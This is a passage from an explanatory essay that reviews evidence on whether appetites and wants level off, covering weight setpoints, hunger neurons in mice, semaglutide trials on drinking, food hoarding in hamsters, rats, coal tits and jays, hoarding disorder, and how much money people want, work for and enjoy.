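The monkeys' weeks of fasting fit a fixed setpoint or an upper limit, and are hard to explain with a settling point alone. But the monkeys had received their extra calories through a tube, and rats that become fat on food they enjoy do not always return to their old weight. Barbara Rolls and colleagues reported in 1980 that rats fed a varied, rich diet for three months stayed obese when they were then given only chow. That result fits a setpoint that has moved.

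People who lose weight after becoming obese also seem to defend the higher weight. They get hungrier and burn less energy at rest, and some of these changes last a long time. A pure settling-point model predicts the lower energy use but not the extra hunger. Speakman's account could explain the hunger only if these people had dropped below their lower limit, which would have to be well above a weight doctors consider healthy.

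No account is generally accepted. *Recent advances in understanding body weight homeostasis in humans* suggests that biological control of body weight may be hard to see in rich societies because surroundings and culture influence eating so strongly. The evidence is consistent with the body resisting weight loss more strongly than weight gain.

By the tests used for the other cases, overeating shows escalation, since intake rises and can stay high for years, but not an absence of satiation, because people on rich diets still stop eating at the end of a meal. Better food can move a person far from the weight that hunger once maintained. Weight usually then settles at a higher plateau, which the body may defend, rather than rising without limit.

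### Mice that press a lever to become hungry

Overeating also depends on what an animal has learned about food, and AgRP neurons take part in that learning. The sight or smell of food silences these neurons within seconds, often before the animal takes a bite, so it was unclear how they could drive the animal to eat. In *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016) used light to stimulate the neurons of well-fed mice for an hour with no food present, then switched off the light and brought food. The mice ate almost as much as they did after a night without food. Even one minute of stimulation raised their intake from 0.14 to 0.34 grams, and most of the effect remained after a 30-minute delay. Similar stimulation of thirst neurons had no lasting effect on drinking.

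The neurons seem to work by making food more rewarding for a while, and mice remember the reward. After one session in which they were given a new kind of pellet following stimulation, mice ate many more of those pellets on later days without stimulation. This learned appetite disappeared after a night with the pellets freely available in their home cage. Mice can also learn to overeat without artificial stimulation. Like the rats that ate without hunger in response to a food cue, the mice in *Control of non-homeostatic feeding in sated mice using associative learning* overate when full in a box where they had earlier eaten while hungry. *Acute inhibition of hunger-sensing AgRP neurons promotes context-specific learning in mice* (Reed, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2023) links this kind of learning to the sudden silencing of the hunger neurons.

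Chen and colleagues then gave six well-fed mice a lever that stimulated their own AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time. The mice had already spent three nights with the lever and plenty of food. They pressed it repeatedly, ate, and pressed again, eating 1.5 grams of food in a session compared with 0.39 grams when the lever did nothing. They also pressed it when the experimenters took the food away. Another six mice, which had learned about the lever without food present, hardly pressed it. The activity of AgRP neurons therefore becomes rewarding only through experience with food, unlike the activity of dopamine neurons, which is rewarding in itself.

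In Keramati and Gutkin's model, no animal gains by raising its own drive in order to reduce it again. The mice might be an exception because the light imitates the signal of a deficit without creating one, and because each press had made the next mouthfuls better. Even so, they had learned to work for a signal of need. This also helps explain the older puzzle of why rats in Olds's era worked for pulses that made them eat. Chen and colleagues' mice did not press a lever to turn the hunger neurons off, which they should have done if hunger were simply an unpleasant state.

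The sessions lasted only two and a half hours, so they can't show whether mice with a permanent hunger lever would keep gaining weight.

### Turning appetite down with a drug

GLP-1 is a hormone that the small intestine and some brain cells release. Drugs such as semaglutide, developed for diabetes and obesity, imitate it at much higher levels than the body produces. Their effect on weight shows how much a change in signalling can alter eating when the available food stays the same. Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, gave 108 people with obesity and alcohol use disorder weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks, without dietary advice. The semaglutide group lost an average of 11.2 kilograms, compared with 2.2 in the placebo group.

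When people stop taking these drugs, their appetite can rebound strongly (Leggio and Simmons, 2026, *GLP-1–targeted therapies for alcohol and other substance use disorders*). The drugs seem to hold weight down while people take them, without permanently lowering the weight that the body defends.

Klausen and colleagues mainly studied drinking. At the start, participants drank heavily on about 17 days out of 30. This fell by about 12 days in the semaglutide group and 8 in the placebo group. Both groups received talking therapy. The placebo group reported drinking almost half as much alcohol as before, but a marker of alcohol in their blood did not change, so their reports probably exaggerated the improvement. The marker did fall in the semaglutide group, which is better evidence that the drug worked. But more than half of that group felt nauseous, compared with 7% on placebo, so many participants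 could have guessed which treatment they were on.

A drug that suppresses appetite might reduce drinking only because alcohol contains calories. In Klausen and colleagues' trial, people who lost more weight on semaglutide also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. But AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes a trial of 50 people in which semaglutide tablets reduced heavy drinking even though weight change over eight weeks did not differ between the groups. The tablets failed on the trial's main measure, craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory, and the drinking results relied on participants' own reports.

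These trials also suggest that the drug affects how much people drink once they have started more than whether they start. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, gave low doses to people who were not trying to cut down. Participants had fewer drinks on the days they drank, but drank on just as many days. In a laboratory session with their favourite drink, those who chose to drink had less on semaglutide than on placebo, though only 25 of the 48 participants provided full data. The tablets likewise reduced drinks per drinking day without clearly reducing average daily consumption. These results fit the idea that the drug adds something like satiation to a reward that normally provides little of it, so people stop sooner once they start drinking. But participants also reported less craving between sessions, so satiation cannot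 be the whole explanation. Leggio and Simmons consider reduced dopamine signalling in reward circuits the best-supported mechanism.

The body's own GLP-1 does not seem to curb drinking the way an artificially strong signal can. Drugs that raise its natural level by slowing its breakdown do not reduce drinking.

Larger studies should make the size of the effect clearer. ABC11's *Could GLP-1 drugs help treat alcohol addiction?* (2026) reports plans for a trial with 622 veterans at 18 American medical centres, with recruitment due to start in August 2026. Gray's *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (2026) describes a survey in which nearly half of drinkers who started a GLP-1 drug said they had cut back within three months, but the survey had no placebo group.

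Results for other addictive drugs are less consistent. Exenatide, an older GLP-1 drug, helped more smokers quit in one trial, but dulaglutide did no better than placebo in another. Semaglutide reduced nicotine craving in a third trial but not the number of cigarettes people smoked, and it made no clear difference to the 31 smokers in Klausen and colleagues' study. In a small unpublished trial, people in treatment for opioid addiction had less craving on liraglutide. Researchers have studied stimulants and gambling much less.

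## Food hoarding in rodents and birds, and hoarding disorder in people

Weight gain tends to level off because a heavier body burns more energy. Food stored in a burrow or under bark doesn't raise the animal's energy use, so the animal could keep adding to it without reaching that limit. A full stomach doesn't physically stop the animal from carrying more food home either. If any natural feeding behaviour is not regulated by a setpoint, hoarding is a likely candidate.

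Animals hoard in two main ways. A larder hoarder, such as a hamster or a bee, brings food to one central place it can defend. A scatter hoarder, such as many jays, chickadees and tits, hides one or a few items in each of many caches, usually because it could not defend a single store. Either kind of store can partly replace body fat as an energy reserve. *The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles* explains that a rodent facing a northern winter without stored food has to migrate, live off its fat, hibernate or steal from animals that stored some.

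### Rats that hoard in proportion to lost weight

Some of the best evidence that bodily need controls hoarding comes from rats in a freezing, zigzag alley. In the experiment in *Rats eating and hoarding as a function of body weight*, the rats could leave a warm shelter for two hours a day to fetch food at −15 °C. The experimenters placed large amounts of food 1, 4 or 16 metres from the shelter, and lowered the rats' weight in stages by leaving longer gaps between sessions. The rats ate about the same amount in each session, however thin they were and however far they had to go. But the more weight they had lost, the more food they carried back to the shelter, and the relation was a straight line:

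mass hoarded = a + b × body weight

Here b is negative, so heavier rats hoard less. Suppose a is 400 grams and b is −1. A 360-gram rat hoards 40 grams of food, a 390-gram rat hoards 10 grams, and a 400-gram rat hoards nothing. The weight at which the line reaches zero is an estimate of the rat's setpoint.

When the food was farther away, the line became less steep, but the estimated setpoint did not change. In the example, a might be 200 and b −0.5. The 360-gram rat would then hoard 20 grams, and the 400-gram rat would still hoard nothing. Distance affected how hard the rats worked to reach the setpoint, but not the weight at which they stopped hoarding.

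The experimenters concluded that a starving rat responds mainly by hoarding rather than by eating more. That may be true only of short sessions, since rats usually eat more after a fast and these rats may already have been eating as much as they could in two hours.

Cabanac and Gosselin (1996), in *Ponderostat*, tested whether hoarding follows body fat in particular. They measured how much three rats hoarded every other day at various body weights, then anaesthetised them and estimated their fat from the electrical conductivity of their bodies. The fatter a rat was, the less it had hoarded, as expected if rats hoard to defend their fat stores. But the experiment used only three rats, and it could not really separate fat from weight because the two rise and fall together.

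The setpoint can change. In *Ever Higher*, Gosselin and Cabanac (1996) used the same line to estimate it in growing Zucker rats, a strain in which some animals inherit obesity. They found that it rose constantly, so these rats could keep hoarding as they gained weight.

### Hamsters that store more without eating more

Hoarding and eating are more separate in hamsters than in rats. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* (Keen-Rhinehart, Ondek and Schneider, 2013) reports that after a fast, Siberian hamsters hoard much more food but eat little or no more than usual. *Food hoarding behaviour in the golden hamster* (Phillips, Robinson and Davey) found the same pattern in golden hamsters that were given food for only a limited time. They did not eat bigger meals, but they took more food away. They depended on these hoards as a reserve. Hamsters that could keep their hoards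 stayed at about the same weight as hamsters with free access to food, while those that could not lost weight rapidly.

The hamster's way of life may explain the pattern. *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior* describes how wild golden hamsters leave their burrows for only about 90 minutes a day, at dawn and dusk. This helps them avoid predators. A hamster that fills its cheek pouches and eats later in safety presumably gets more food out of that time than one that stops to eat.

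If a hoard extends the body's reserves, a hamster should store less when its food is richer and more when it has lost fat. Both predictions hold, but only roughly. In *Caloric density affects food hoarding and intake by Siberian hamsters* (Wood, 1996), hamsters switched to a high-fat diet hoarded less and gained weight. Their hoarding returned to its earlier level when they went back to ordinary pellets. Other hamsters received pellets diluted with cellulose, which contains no usable calories. They hoarded more when the food had 25% fewer calories, and more again when it had 50% fewer. The hamsters seemed to be adjusting the calories in their hoards, but not precisely.

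Surgery gives a more direct test, because it removes fat without a fast. Earlier work had shown that hamsters hoard more after losing fat this way. *Fat pad-specific effects of lipectomy on foraging, food hoarding, and food intake* reports that removing more fat did not increase hoarding further over 12 weeks. When the hamsters had to turn a running wheel ten times to earn each pellet, those that had lost only the fat pads near the testes increased their hoarding more than those that had also lost the pads in the groin.

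This does not fit well with the simplest version of the reserve theory, in which the body adds up its fat and its stored food and holds the total at a setpoint. A body that worked this way would store more food after a bigger loss. The straight-line relationship in rats seems to support the theory better, but those rats had lost weight by going without food, which changes gut contents and many hormones as well as the amount of fat. Hamsters clearly respond to a loss of reserves, but they do not seem to track its exact size.

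The same hormones affect storing and eating, though not equally. Ghrelin, a stomach hormone, rises during a fast. Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues describe hamsters that received enough ghrelin to imitate a 48-hour fast. They ate slightly more at first, then hoarded far more for a long time. Leptin reduced the extra hoarding that followed either a fast or a dose of ghrelin.

The brain circuits for storing food and eating it also differ in part, so a signal that stops an animal eating does not necessarily stop it hoarding. Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule in the brain, increases both behaviours but acts through a different receptor for each. When researchers damaged the arcuate nucleus, a part of the hypothalamus involved in hunger, in hamsters, this reduced neuropeptide Y's effect on eating but not on hoarding.

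People resemble hamsters in that they don't typically overeat after going without food but do buy more groceries the longer it has been since their last meal.

### Coal tits that hide bitter nuts

Some hoarding seems to have little to do with need. In *Responses of coal tits (Periparus ater) to aversive food*, O'Hagan, Donley and colleagues (2025) describe an example they found by accident. They were trying to teach coal tits, small birds that hide food in many scattered places, to choose the correct side of a feeder. A correct choice earned a plain piece of peanut, and a wrong one earned a piece soaked in bitter quinine. The birds never learned the rule, and they kept hiding the bitter pieces.

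O'Hagan and colleagues then ran a second experiment with larger pieces, which the birds could take freely from a platform. Seven birds provided data in the first experiment and six in the second, all after an hour and a half without food. The table shows what happened to the pieces the birds took.

| Pieces of peanut | Eaten completely | Hidden | Dropped and left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, plain | 71% | 16% | 12% |
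| Small, bitter | 22% | 45% | 32% |
| Large, plain | 3% to 67%, depending on the bird | 66% | 8% |
| Large, bitter | None | 55% | 36% |

The birds clearly disliked the quinine. Yet in the first experiment they hid nearly half of the bitter nuts they took, and they were as likely to hide an unfinished bitter nut as an unfinished plain one. In the second experiment they favoured plain nuts but still hid more than half of the bitter ones. They could have dropped a bitter nut and fetched another from the platform, where plenty remained.

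Half an hour after the hiding session in the second experiment, the birds returned to the room, which contained no other food. They retrieved about a third of their nuts of each type, so they apparently did not remember which caches held bitter nuts. They then hid 66% of the retrieved nuts again.

O'Hagan and colleagues conclude that hoarding in these birds is compulsive and automatic. They suggest that the urge to hoard is always strong and competes with the urge to eat. A hungry bird starts eating a nut, but after a few bites its urge to eat becomes weaker than its urge to hoard, so it hides the rest. This could also explain why tits hoard mostly in autumn. *Seasonal changes in the hippocampal formation of hoarding and non-hoarding tits* reports that hoarding by willow tits peaks in September, when food is plentiful. In winter, a bird with an equally strong urge to hoard would eat nearly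 everything it found. O'Hagan and colleagues predict that birds with unlimited food in late winter would hoard intensely again, and informal observations at bird feeders support this.

If this is right, hoarding never satiates these birds, and they stop only when food runs out or another motive takes over. The experiments cannot show this. In the second experiment, each bird was offered 60 pieces of food over three sessions and took about 42 on average. A session could end after an hour or after the bird had been inactive for ten minutes, so some birds may have stopped because they had hoarded enough.

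"Compulsive" also has a weaker meaning here than it has for the mice that accepted electric shocks to stimulate their dopamine neurons. A coal tit lost very little by hiding a bitter nut, and the nut was still food, since the birds finished some of the bitter nuts they retrieved when there was nothing else in the room. A wild bird would benefit from a rule of hiding whatever it has not eaten, because even a bad nut is better than no food in winter.

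The birds also avoided bitter nuts when they could recognise them. O'Hagan and colleagues dyed plain and bitter nuts different colours, and three birds learned which colour was bitter. These birds took no bitter nuts in the sessions that followed. The automatic part of the behaviour therefore seems to begin once a bird has a nut in its beak.

*Evaluating an Animal Model of Compulsive Hoarding in Humans* (Andrews-McClymont, Lilienfeld and Duke, 2013) reviews experiments in which electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus made well-fed rats hoard, including some that had never hoarded before. In one experiment, a meal stopped the rats from eating but not from hoarding. As with the pulses that made rats eat, the current may have made food more attractive without creating any need for it. Experiments with implanted electrodes are weak evidence of how often this happens in nature. But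 the paper also describes a strain of rats that, without electrodes, kept hoarding when full for longer than two other strains did.

Fear as well as need can make rats hoard. Rats hoarded more when experimenters frightened them by putting them in a strange cage, perhaps because they prefer to have food in a safe place. Older experiments disagree about the effect of hunger. One researcher concluded in 1943 that rats hoard only after going without food, another concluded in 1947 that deprivation is neither necessary nor sufficient for hoarding, and a 1953 study found that deprivation reduced it. Most of the evidence still points to hunger as an important cause.

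### Jays that adjust what they hide

Experiments on jays suggest that hoarding need not be so automatic. A jay that has eaten its fill of one food still wants others, an effect known as specific satiety. Researchers have used this effect to test whether the food jays hide depends on what they want at the time.

Brea, Clayton and Gerstner (2023), in *Computational models of episodic-like memory in food-caching birds*, compared several models of caching with the results of 28 experiments. In five experiments on specific satiety, a model in which hunger for a food affects how much of it a jay hides did clearly better than one in which neither hunger nor past behaviour matters. A third model, in which the urge to hide food depends on how much the bird has recently hidden, fitted one of the five experiments better than the hunger model did and two worse. Hiding food may therefore reduce a jay's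 urge to hide more, but eating seems to matter at least as much.

Jays can also store food they do not want at the moment. *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays' caching for the future* (Amodio, Brea and colleagues, 2021) describes experiments in which jays that had just eaten their fill of one food still preferred to hide it, because they would lack it when they returned to their caches. A simple hunger drive would have made them hide the other food.

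In another experiment that Amodio and colleagues discuss, scrub-jays spent each of six mornings in one of two compartments. One always had food for the first two hours of the day and the other never did. On the sixth evening, the birds could hide food in both compartments for the first time, and they put more in the one where they had gone hungry. This looks like planning for the next morning, but it could also be a habit of spreading food evenly, which would protect a bird from a thief that raids one place.

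Amodio and colleagues tested these two explanations in an experiment where they predicted opposite results. Eurasian jays visited three compartments over nine days and then hid food wherever they liked. They spread it evenly across all three, which fitted neither prediction. The study started with only nine birds, but the result weakens the case that jays plan ahead. Brea and colleagues weaken it further with a model that includes hunger, memory and simple trial-and-error learning but no ability to imagine the future. The model could reproduce the main findings of the 28 experiments.

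Experience can restrain jays' hoarding, which matters more to the question of runaway hoarding than whether jays plan. In one experiment, researchers secretly moved the worms that jays had hidden in tray A to tray B. After two rounds of this, the jays mostly used tray B, while jays whose caches had been left alone went on using tray A. Scrub-jays also learned to stop hiding a food that had always gone bad by the time they returned. The coal tit results do not contradict these findings, because the coal tits had only three rounds of hiding and retrieval, with nuts that all looked alike, and so had much less chance to learn.

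Even scrub-jays sometimes hide inedible objects when they have no food, as Andrews-McClymont and colleagues note. The behaviour can evidently continue when it meets no need, at least when the birds have no food to hide.

### Why an animal should hide more than it needs

Some hoards are so large that scatter hoarders seem not to know when to stop. Brea and colleagues report that wild jays and nutcrackers hide food in thousands of places for hours to months, and recover their own caches with a probability of 50–99%. At those rates, a bird with 5,000 caches would fail to recover between 50 and 2,500 of them.

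But an animal may have good reason to hide more food than it recovers. Suppose it needs 100 items to survive the winter, and each item it hides has an independent 50% chance of being lost. If it hides exactly 100, it will almost certainly starve, because losing even one would leave it short. If it hides 200, it will have 100 left on average, so it has only about an even chance of having enough.

| Items hidden | Chance that at least 100 survive |
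|---|---|
| 200 | 53% |
| 235 | 99% |
| 248 | 99.9% |
| 259 | 99.99% |

An animal that wants to be 99% safe should therefore hide about 235 items, more than twice what it needs. In a typical year about 117 will survive, and the animal will leave 17 uneaten. It will have prepared sensibly for a fixed need, though someone who counted the leftovers might conclude that it had stored food without regard to need.

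No finite number of caches makes the animal completely safe, because there is always some chance that fewer than the 100 it needs will survive. Each extra cache therefore reduces the risk of starving, but by less and less. The 201st reduces it by 2.8 percentage points and the 236th by only 0.14.

Even a small risk or effort is then enough to stop the animal. Suppose that on each trip to hide an item, the animal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by a predator. After about 250 caches, another trip is more likely to get the animal killed than to save it from starvation. The rats in the cold alley likewise carried less food home when they had farther to go.

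Theft can limit how much food is worth storing in two ways. If an animal keeps all its food in one larder, and a thief has a one-in-two chance of emptying it, the animal's chance of surviving is the same whether it stores 100 items or 10,000. It would do better to guard the larder than to add to it. For a scatter hoarder, extra caches may attract thieves or make the existing caches easier to find. Suppose each cache holds one item, and the share of caches that survives is 80% minus a tenth of a percentage point for every cache. An animal with 200 caches then keeps 120 items. The most it can keep is 160, with 400 caches, and with 500 it keeps only 150.

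Spoilage limits how far ahead an animal can usefully store food, so a hoard of nuts can last through a winter but a hoard of worms can't. If half of the remaining food goes bad every month, an animal has to hide 64 items now to have one left in six months, and 4,096 to have one left in a year.

People who save money for an uncertain future face a similar calculation, except that money does not rot. The hoarding by the coal tits and the stimulated rats is harder to explain as insurance against losing food, because the animals stored unpleasant food or stored food without having lost any reserves. Neither case shows a hoard growing without limit.

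### Hoarding disorder in people

A person with hoarding disorder has lasting difficulty throwing things away, whatever their value to others. The person feels a strong urge to save them or distress at parting with them, and possessions build up until rooms can't be used as intended. Doctors diagnose the disorder only if the problem causes serious distress or interferes with daily life, and if no other condition explains it better. The dangers include mould, vermin and falling piles.

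Earlier estimates of how many people have hoarding disorder ranged from 1.5% to 6% of the population, according to *Prevalence of Hoarding Disorder* (2019). Postlethwaite (2018), in *The Emotional Experience of Hoarding Disorder*, combined 11 studies with 53,378 participants and estimated 2.5%, with a plausible range of 1.7% to 3.6%. Men and women have the disorder at similar rates, according to Morein-Zamir and Ahluwalia (2023), in *Hoarding disorder*.

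Hoarding disorder can override vital needs, since some people give up a safe home for their possessions. It is less clear that people with the disorder want more and more. Many acquire too much, but the diagnosis requires only that they have trouble discarding things. Someone who brings home five objects a week and throws out four will have an extra 1,040 after 20 years, without ever having wanted more than five a week. This gradual accumulation may partly explain why symptoms tend to worsen with age.

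The reasons people give also differ from a simple desire for more. Some keep an object because they might need it one day. Each object may well have a small chance of being useful, like each extra cache in the example above, but the person seems to give too little weight to the drawbacks of keeping it. Others keep things because they associate them with memories or people, which has no obvious parallel in hoarding animals.

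Andrews-McClymont and colleagues compared human hoarding with hoarding in birds, rats and other primates, and judged rats the most promising model. Rats, like people, usually keep their hoards in one place and hoard more as they get older, and in both species the tendency is partly inherited. Small doses of amphetamine increased hoarding in rats and in people, while larger doses stopped it, though the human evidence is very limited. Birds are a weaker model because most scatter what they store. Monkeys and apes are more closely related to people, but researchers have hardly ever seen them hoard.

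The comparison with rats has serious gaps. Laboratory rats mostly hoard food, whereas people with hoarding disorder mostly keep objects they cannot eat, although some reports describe wild rats collecting inedible, often shiny, things. Because hoarding is normal behavior in rats, a useful model of the human disorder would need rats that hoard abnormally. The brain evidence is also inconsistent. According to one theory, people hoard when damage to the cortex releases an urge that it normally restrains, but damage to the medial prefrontal cortex makes rats hoard less. Andrews-McClymont and colleagues call the case for an animal model provisional.

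If the disorder were an exaggerated form of the hamster's response to lost reserves, we might expect people who have it to have experienced scarcity. The evidence for that is mixed. In *Understanding hoarding behaviours in the context of homelessness*, people with both hoarding problems and experience of homelessness reported more material deprivation early in life than either comparison group. The people with hoarding disorder in one comparison group had the most severe symptoms in the study but reported no more early deprivation than the other comparison group.

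## How much money people want

Unlike possessions, money in a bank takes up no room. It also escapes the rot and theft that limit animals' stores, though inflation can reduce its value. Money buys food, warmth, medicine and safety, so a person who has met one need still has plenty of uses for it, whereas a store of nuts serves only one need. The body also has no signal for having enough money like the gut signals that end a meal, so people who want to stop at "enough" have to decide how much that is and keep track of what they have.

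This makes money a hard case for the view that satiable drives keep goals bounded. The creature in the earlier coin example stopped collecting at 44 coins, but it had a single predictable need and knew exactly what each coin was worth to it.

Wanting more money, working to get it and being happier once you have it are separate things. A clerk who daydreams about winning the lottery wants more money without working for it, and a banker who works 80 hours a week may be no happier for the extra pay.

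### The price of an ideal life

*Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants* (Bain and Bongiorno, 2022) surveyed 7,860 people on six continents. It asked them to imagine an absolutely ideal life and say how much money it would take, ignoring how hard the money would be to get. The options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, enough at the time to make someone the richest person in the world.

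In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries most chose $1 million or less. But in every country, between 8% and 39% of people wanted as much money as they could get.

People with unlimited wants tended to be younger, to live in cities and to value power, success and independence. They were no more common in poor countries than in rich ones, which counts against the idea that unlimited wants come mainly from deprivation. They were more common in countries that put the group before the individual and accept large differences in power. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) reports that Indonesia had the most, but China, which has both traits, had few.

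The limits that most people gave are very high. Ten million dollars spread over 50 years is $200,000 a year, more than most people ever earn in a year. Someone who wants no more than $10 million will probably never reach it, so they may spend their working life behaving just like someone whose desire for money has no limit.

The question was also only about what an ideal life would cost, so a person who chose $10 million might gladly accept another million. Choosing $100 billion required no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what a person would give up to be rich. Some may have wanted to give the money away. Most people were also guessing how they would feel with sums they had never had, and their idea of enough could change if they got them.

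### Do new wants replace old ones?

The economist Richard Easterlin argued that people want more as they get more. He and his colleagues used a large American study, run from 1975 to 1991, in which people reported which of ten desirable goods they had and which they wanted. The list included a second car, a vacation home, nice clothes and travel. According to Bain's *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Easterlin concluded that people wanted about two more goods than they had, and that this gap stayed the same as their incomes rose. If so, people have a setpoint for possessions that rises as fast as their possessions do.

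Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalyzed the same data in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*. They included all 11,865 participants, while some earlier analyses had covered only certain ages and years. They also used reported incomes, which some earlier work had replaced with education. About a third of the participants had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average.

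Reviewers objected that ten goods cannot include everything a person might want. Bain replies that nobody raised this problem when Easterlin used the same list. That is a fair complaint about the journals, but the objection is still a good one. By this measure, someone who owns all ten goods has no unfulfilled wants, even if they want a yacht. Richer people acquire all ten sooner, so they would seem more satisfied even if their wants were endless.

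Other questions in the survey avoid this problem. When people were asked whether they wanted a lot of money, or a job that pays much more than average, only about half wanted either. The share who wanted wealth also grew between the 1970s and the 1990s. A fixed feature of human nature would not change that quickly, so people's surroundings must affect how much they want.

Bain reports two further reactions from economists, though this is only one side's account of the dispute. Some reviewers held that insatiability is a founding principle of economics and that only very strong evidence could overturn it. One journal's editor rejected the paper partly on the grounds that hardly any economists believe in literal insatiability. These reactions conflict less than they seem to, because the formal assumption in economics is weaker than the textbook slogan that wants are unlimited. The assumption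 is only that, whatever goods people have, they would prefer some slightly different collection. Someone whose next dollar is worth almost nothing can still satisfy it.

### Earning more chocolate than one can eat

Testing whether people work for more than they can use requires knowing how much they can use. This is nearly impossible with money, because people might be saving for retirement, an emergency or their children. The psychologist Christopher Hsee and colleagues removed these reasons to save in *Overearning* (2013) by rewarding people with chocolate that they could not take home.

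Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) describes how each participant sat at a computer listening to pleasant piano music. Pressing a button interrupted the music with a short, harsh noise like wood being sawn. The noise stood in for work. High earners got a chocolate for every 20 presses, and low earners got one for every 120. Participants knew from the start that they could eat the chocolates afterwards but had to leave behind any they didn't eat.

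The high earners earned an average of 10.7 chocolates and ate 4.3. The low earners earned 2.5. HuffPost reports that the high earners had predicted eating 3.75, so misjudging their appetites does not explain why they earned so many.

Hsee and colleagues call this mindless accumulation, meaning that people work until they feel tired rather than until they have enough. If that is right, people should do about the same amount of work whatever the pay. The averages work out to about 215 presses for the high earners and 300 for the low earners, so better pay may have made people work a little less. But a high earner who wanted four chocolates needed only 80 presses. As with hamsters that store more food without eating more, the limit on how much these people ate did not limit how much they collected.

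In another experiment, participants earned jokes, which then appeared on the screen over a fixed three minutes. Anyone who earned too many had no time to read them properly, and the best number averaged 6.6. People who started straight away earned 11.3 on average, while those first asked how many jokes they wanted earned 6.9 and were happier at the end.

The joke experiment replicated the result with a different reward, though the same team ran both experiments. It also suggests that the tendency is easy to disrupt, since a single question removed almost all of the surplus. By contrast, some of the mice that stimulated their own dopamine neurons continued despite electric shocks. The people in the experiments had little to do except listen to music, so they gave up little by hearing a few unnecessary noises. Hsee presents overearning at work as a possibility for others to test in the field.

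### Do taxi drivers stop at a daily target?

Many taxi drivers choose their own hours, so they can stop when they have earned enough for the day. A driver who aims for $200 will work ten hours on a slow day that brings in $20 an hour, but only eight hours on a day that brings in $25. Standard economic theory predicts that drivers will work longer on good days, when each hour earns more. A daily target would act as a setpoint for money, with earnings counted from zero each morning.

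In 1997 Colin Camerer and colleagues found that New York drivers worked shorter days when they earned more per hour. *Understanding working time and relocation choices of ridehailing drivers* (2024) explains how a daily target could cause this. The finding did not hold up well. The economist Henry Farber found mixed evidence in 2008, according to *Semiparametric Estimation of Dynamic Discrete-Choice Models* (2016). In 2014, with much fuller data, he found strong evidence for the standard theory.

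One problem with the early method is division bias. Researchers calculate hourly earnings by dividing a day's takings by the hours worked, so a mistake in the hours also distorts hourly earnings, in the opposite direction. Suppose a driver works eight hours on each of two days and takes $160 each time, or $20 an hour. If the records wrongly show ten hours for one day and 6.4 for the other, the driver seems to have earned $16 an hour on the long day and $25 an hour on the short one. This looks like the behavior of someone who stops work on reaching a daily target, even though the driver's hours and takings were the same on both days. Such mistakes are easy to make because a recorded shift may include time spent on personal errands.

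An experiment can avoid the problem by changing the pay at random. Ekman, Jakobsson and Kotsadam (2026) did this in *Labor Supply among Homeless Street-Paper Sellers* with 109 people who sell a magazine in Stockholm, most of them homeless or without secure housing. The sellers normally kept 40 kronor per copy. For one month, 56 sellers, chosen by coin flip, earned an extra 10 kronor for each copy they sold by mobile payment. The other 53 got their bonus the next month.

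The sellers with the bonus sold more, and they seem to have worked longer hours on more days. A seller with a fixed target would have reached it sooner and sold less. When Ekman and colleagues applied the method of the early taxi studies to the same people's earlier sales, it wrongly suggested strong income targeting. The apparent effect shrank towards zero when they used the weather to correct for division bias. Sellers also tended to work more on the day after a good one.

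The size of the response is uncertain. The bonus also gave poor sellers more cash to buy copies, and sellers waiting for their own bonus month may have saved some effort for it. Both would make the higher pay look more effective than it was.

In most of the other experiments reviewed by Ekman and colleagues, people worked more when pay was temporarily higher. Uber drivers did so when researchers randomly varied their commission. Swiss bicycle messengers also worked more in total but put in less effort per hour. But bicycle-taxi drivers in Kenya worked according to how much cash they needed that day, so people may work toward something like an income target when a particular bill is due.

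People can aim for an income target only if they keep track of what they earn, whereas a thirsty animal doesn't need to count its mouthfuls. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (Adamo and Cantarella, 2026) studied 1,632 people in Britain who earn money by taking part in online studies. In a short task that kept the pay on the screen, pay below what people expected affected their effort about twice as much as pay above it. This difference disappeared in their ordinary working week. People who could not accurately recall their earnings also responded much less to unexpected changes in pay.

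Most of this evidence is against a daily setpoint for money, but it does not show that people want money without limit. Someone who needed a fixed sum for a lifetime would also work more on well-paid days, because that is the quickest way to earn it.

### Does happiness level off?

If money stopped making people happier at some income, that income could reasonably count as "enough". In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that Americans' average happiness rose with income and then levelled off somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000 a year. They used more than 450,000 responses to a survey that asked yes-or-no questions about people's feelings the day before. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth found no levelling off among 33,391 employed Americans, who had rated their feelings on their phones at random moments.

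The two sides then worked together on *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), which traces the disagreement to the yes-or-no questions. Most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the survey could separate unhappy people from everyone else but not happy people from very happy ones. In Killingsworth's more sensitive data, happiness levelled off at about $100,000 only among the least happy 15–20% of people at each income. It kept rising for people in the middle of the happiness range, and for those near the top it rose faster above $100,000 than below.

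Even this smaller plateau is doubtful. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the 2023 paper took its threshold from the 2010 study instead of estimating it from the new data. When Arslan estimated the shape of the curve from the data, there was no clear levelling off before $200,000, and few participants earned more than that.

Other studies also mostly find that wellbeing rises steadily with income. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world* reported that people's ratings of their lives stop improving at $95,000. But Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well‐Being and Income*, compared both people within countries and whole countries, and found no such point. *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing* used algorithms that do not assume any particular curve, and the results closely matched the steady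 rise that most researchers assume.

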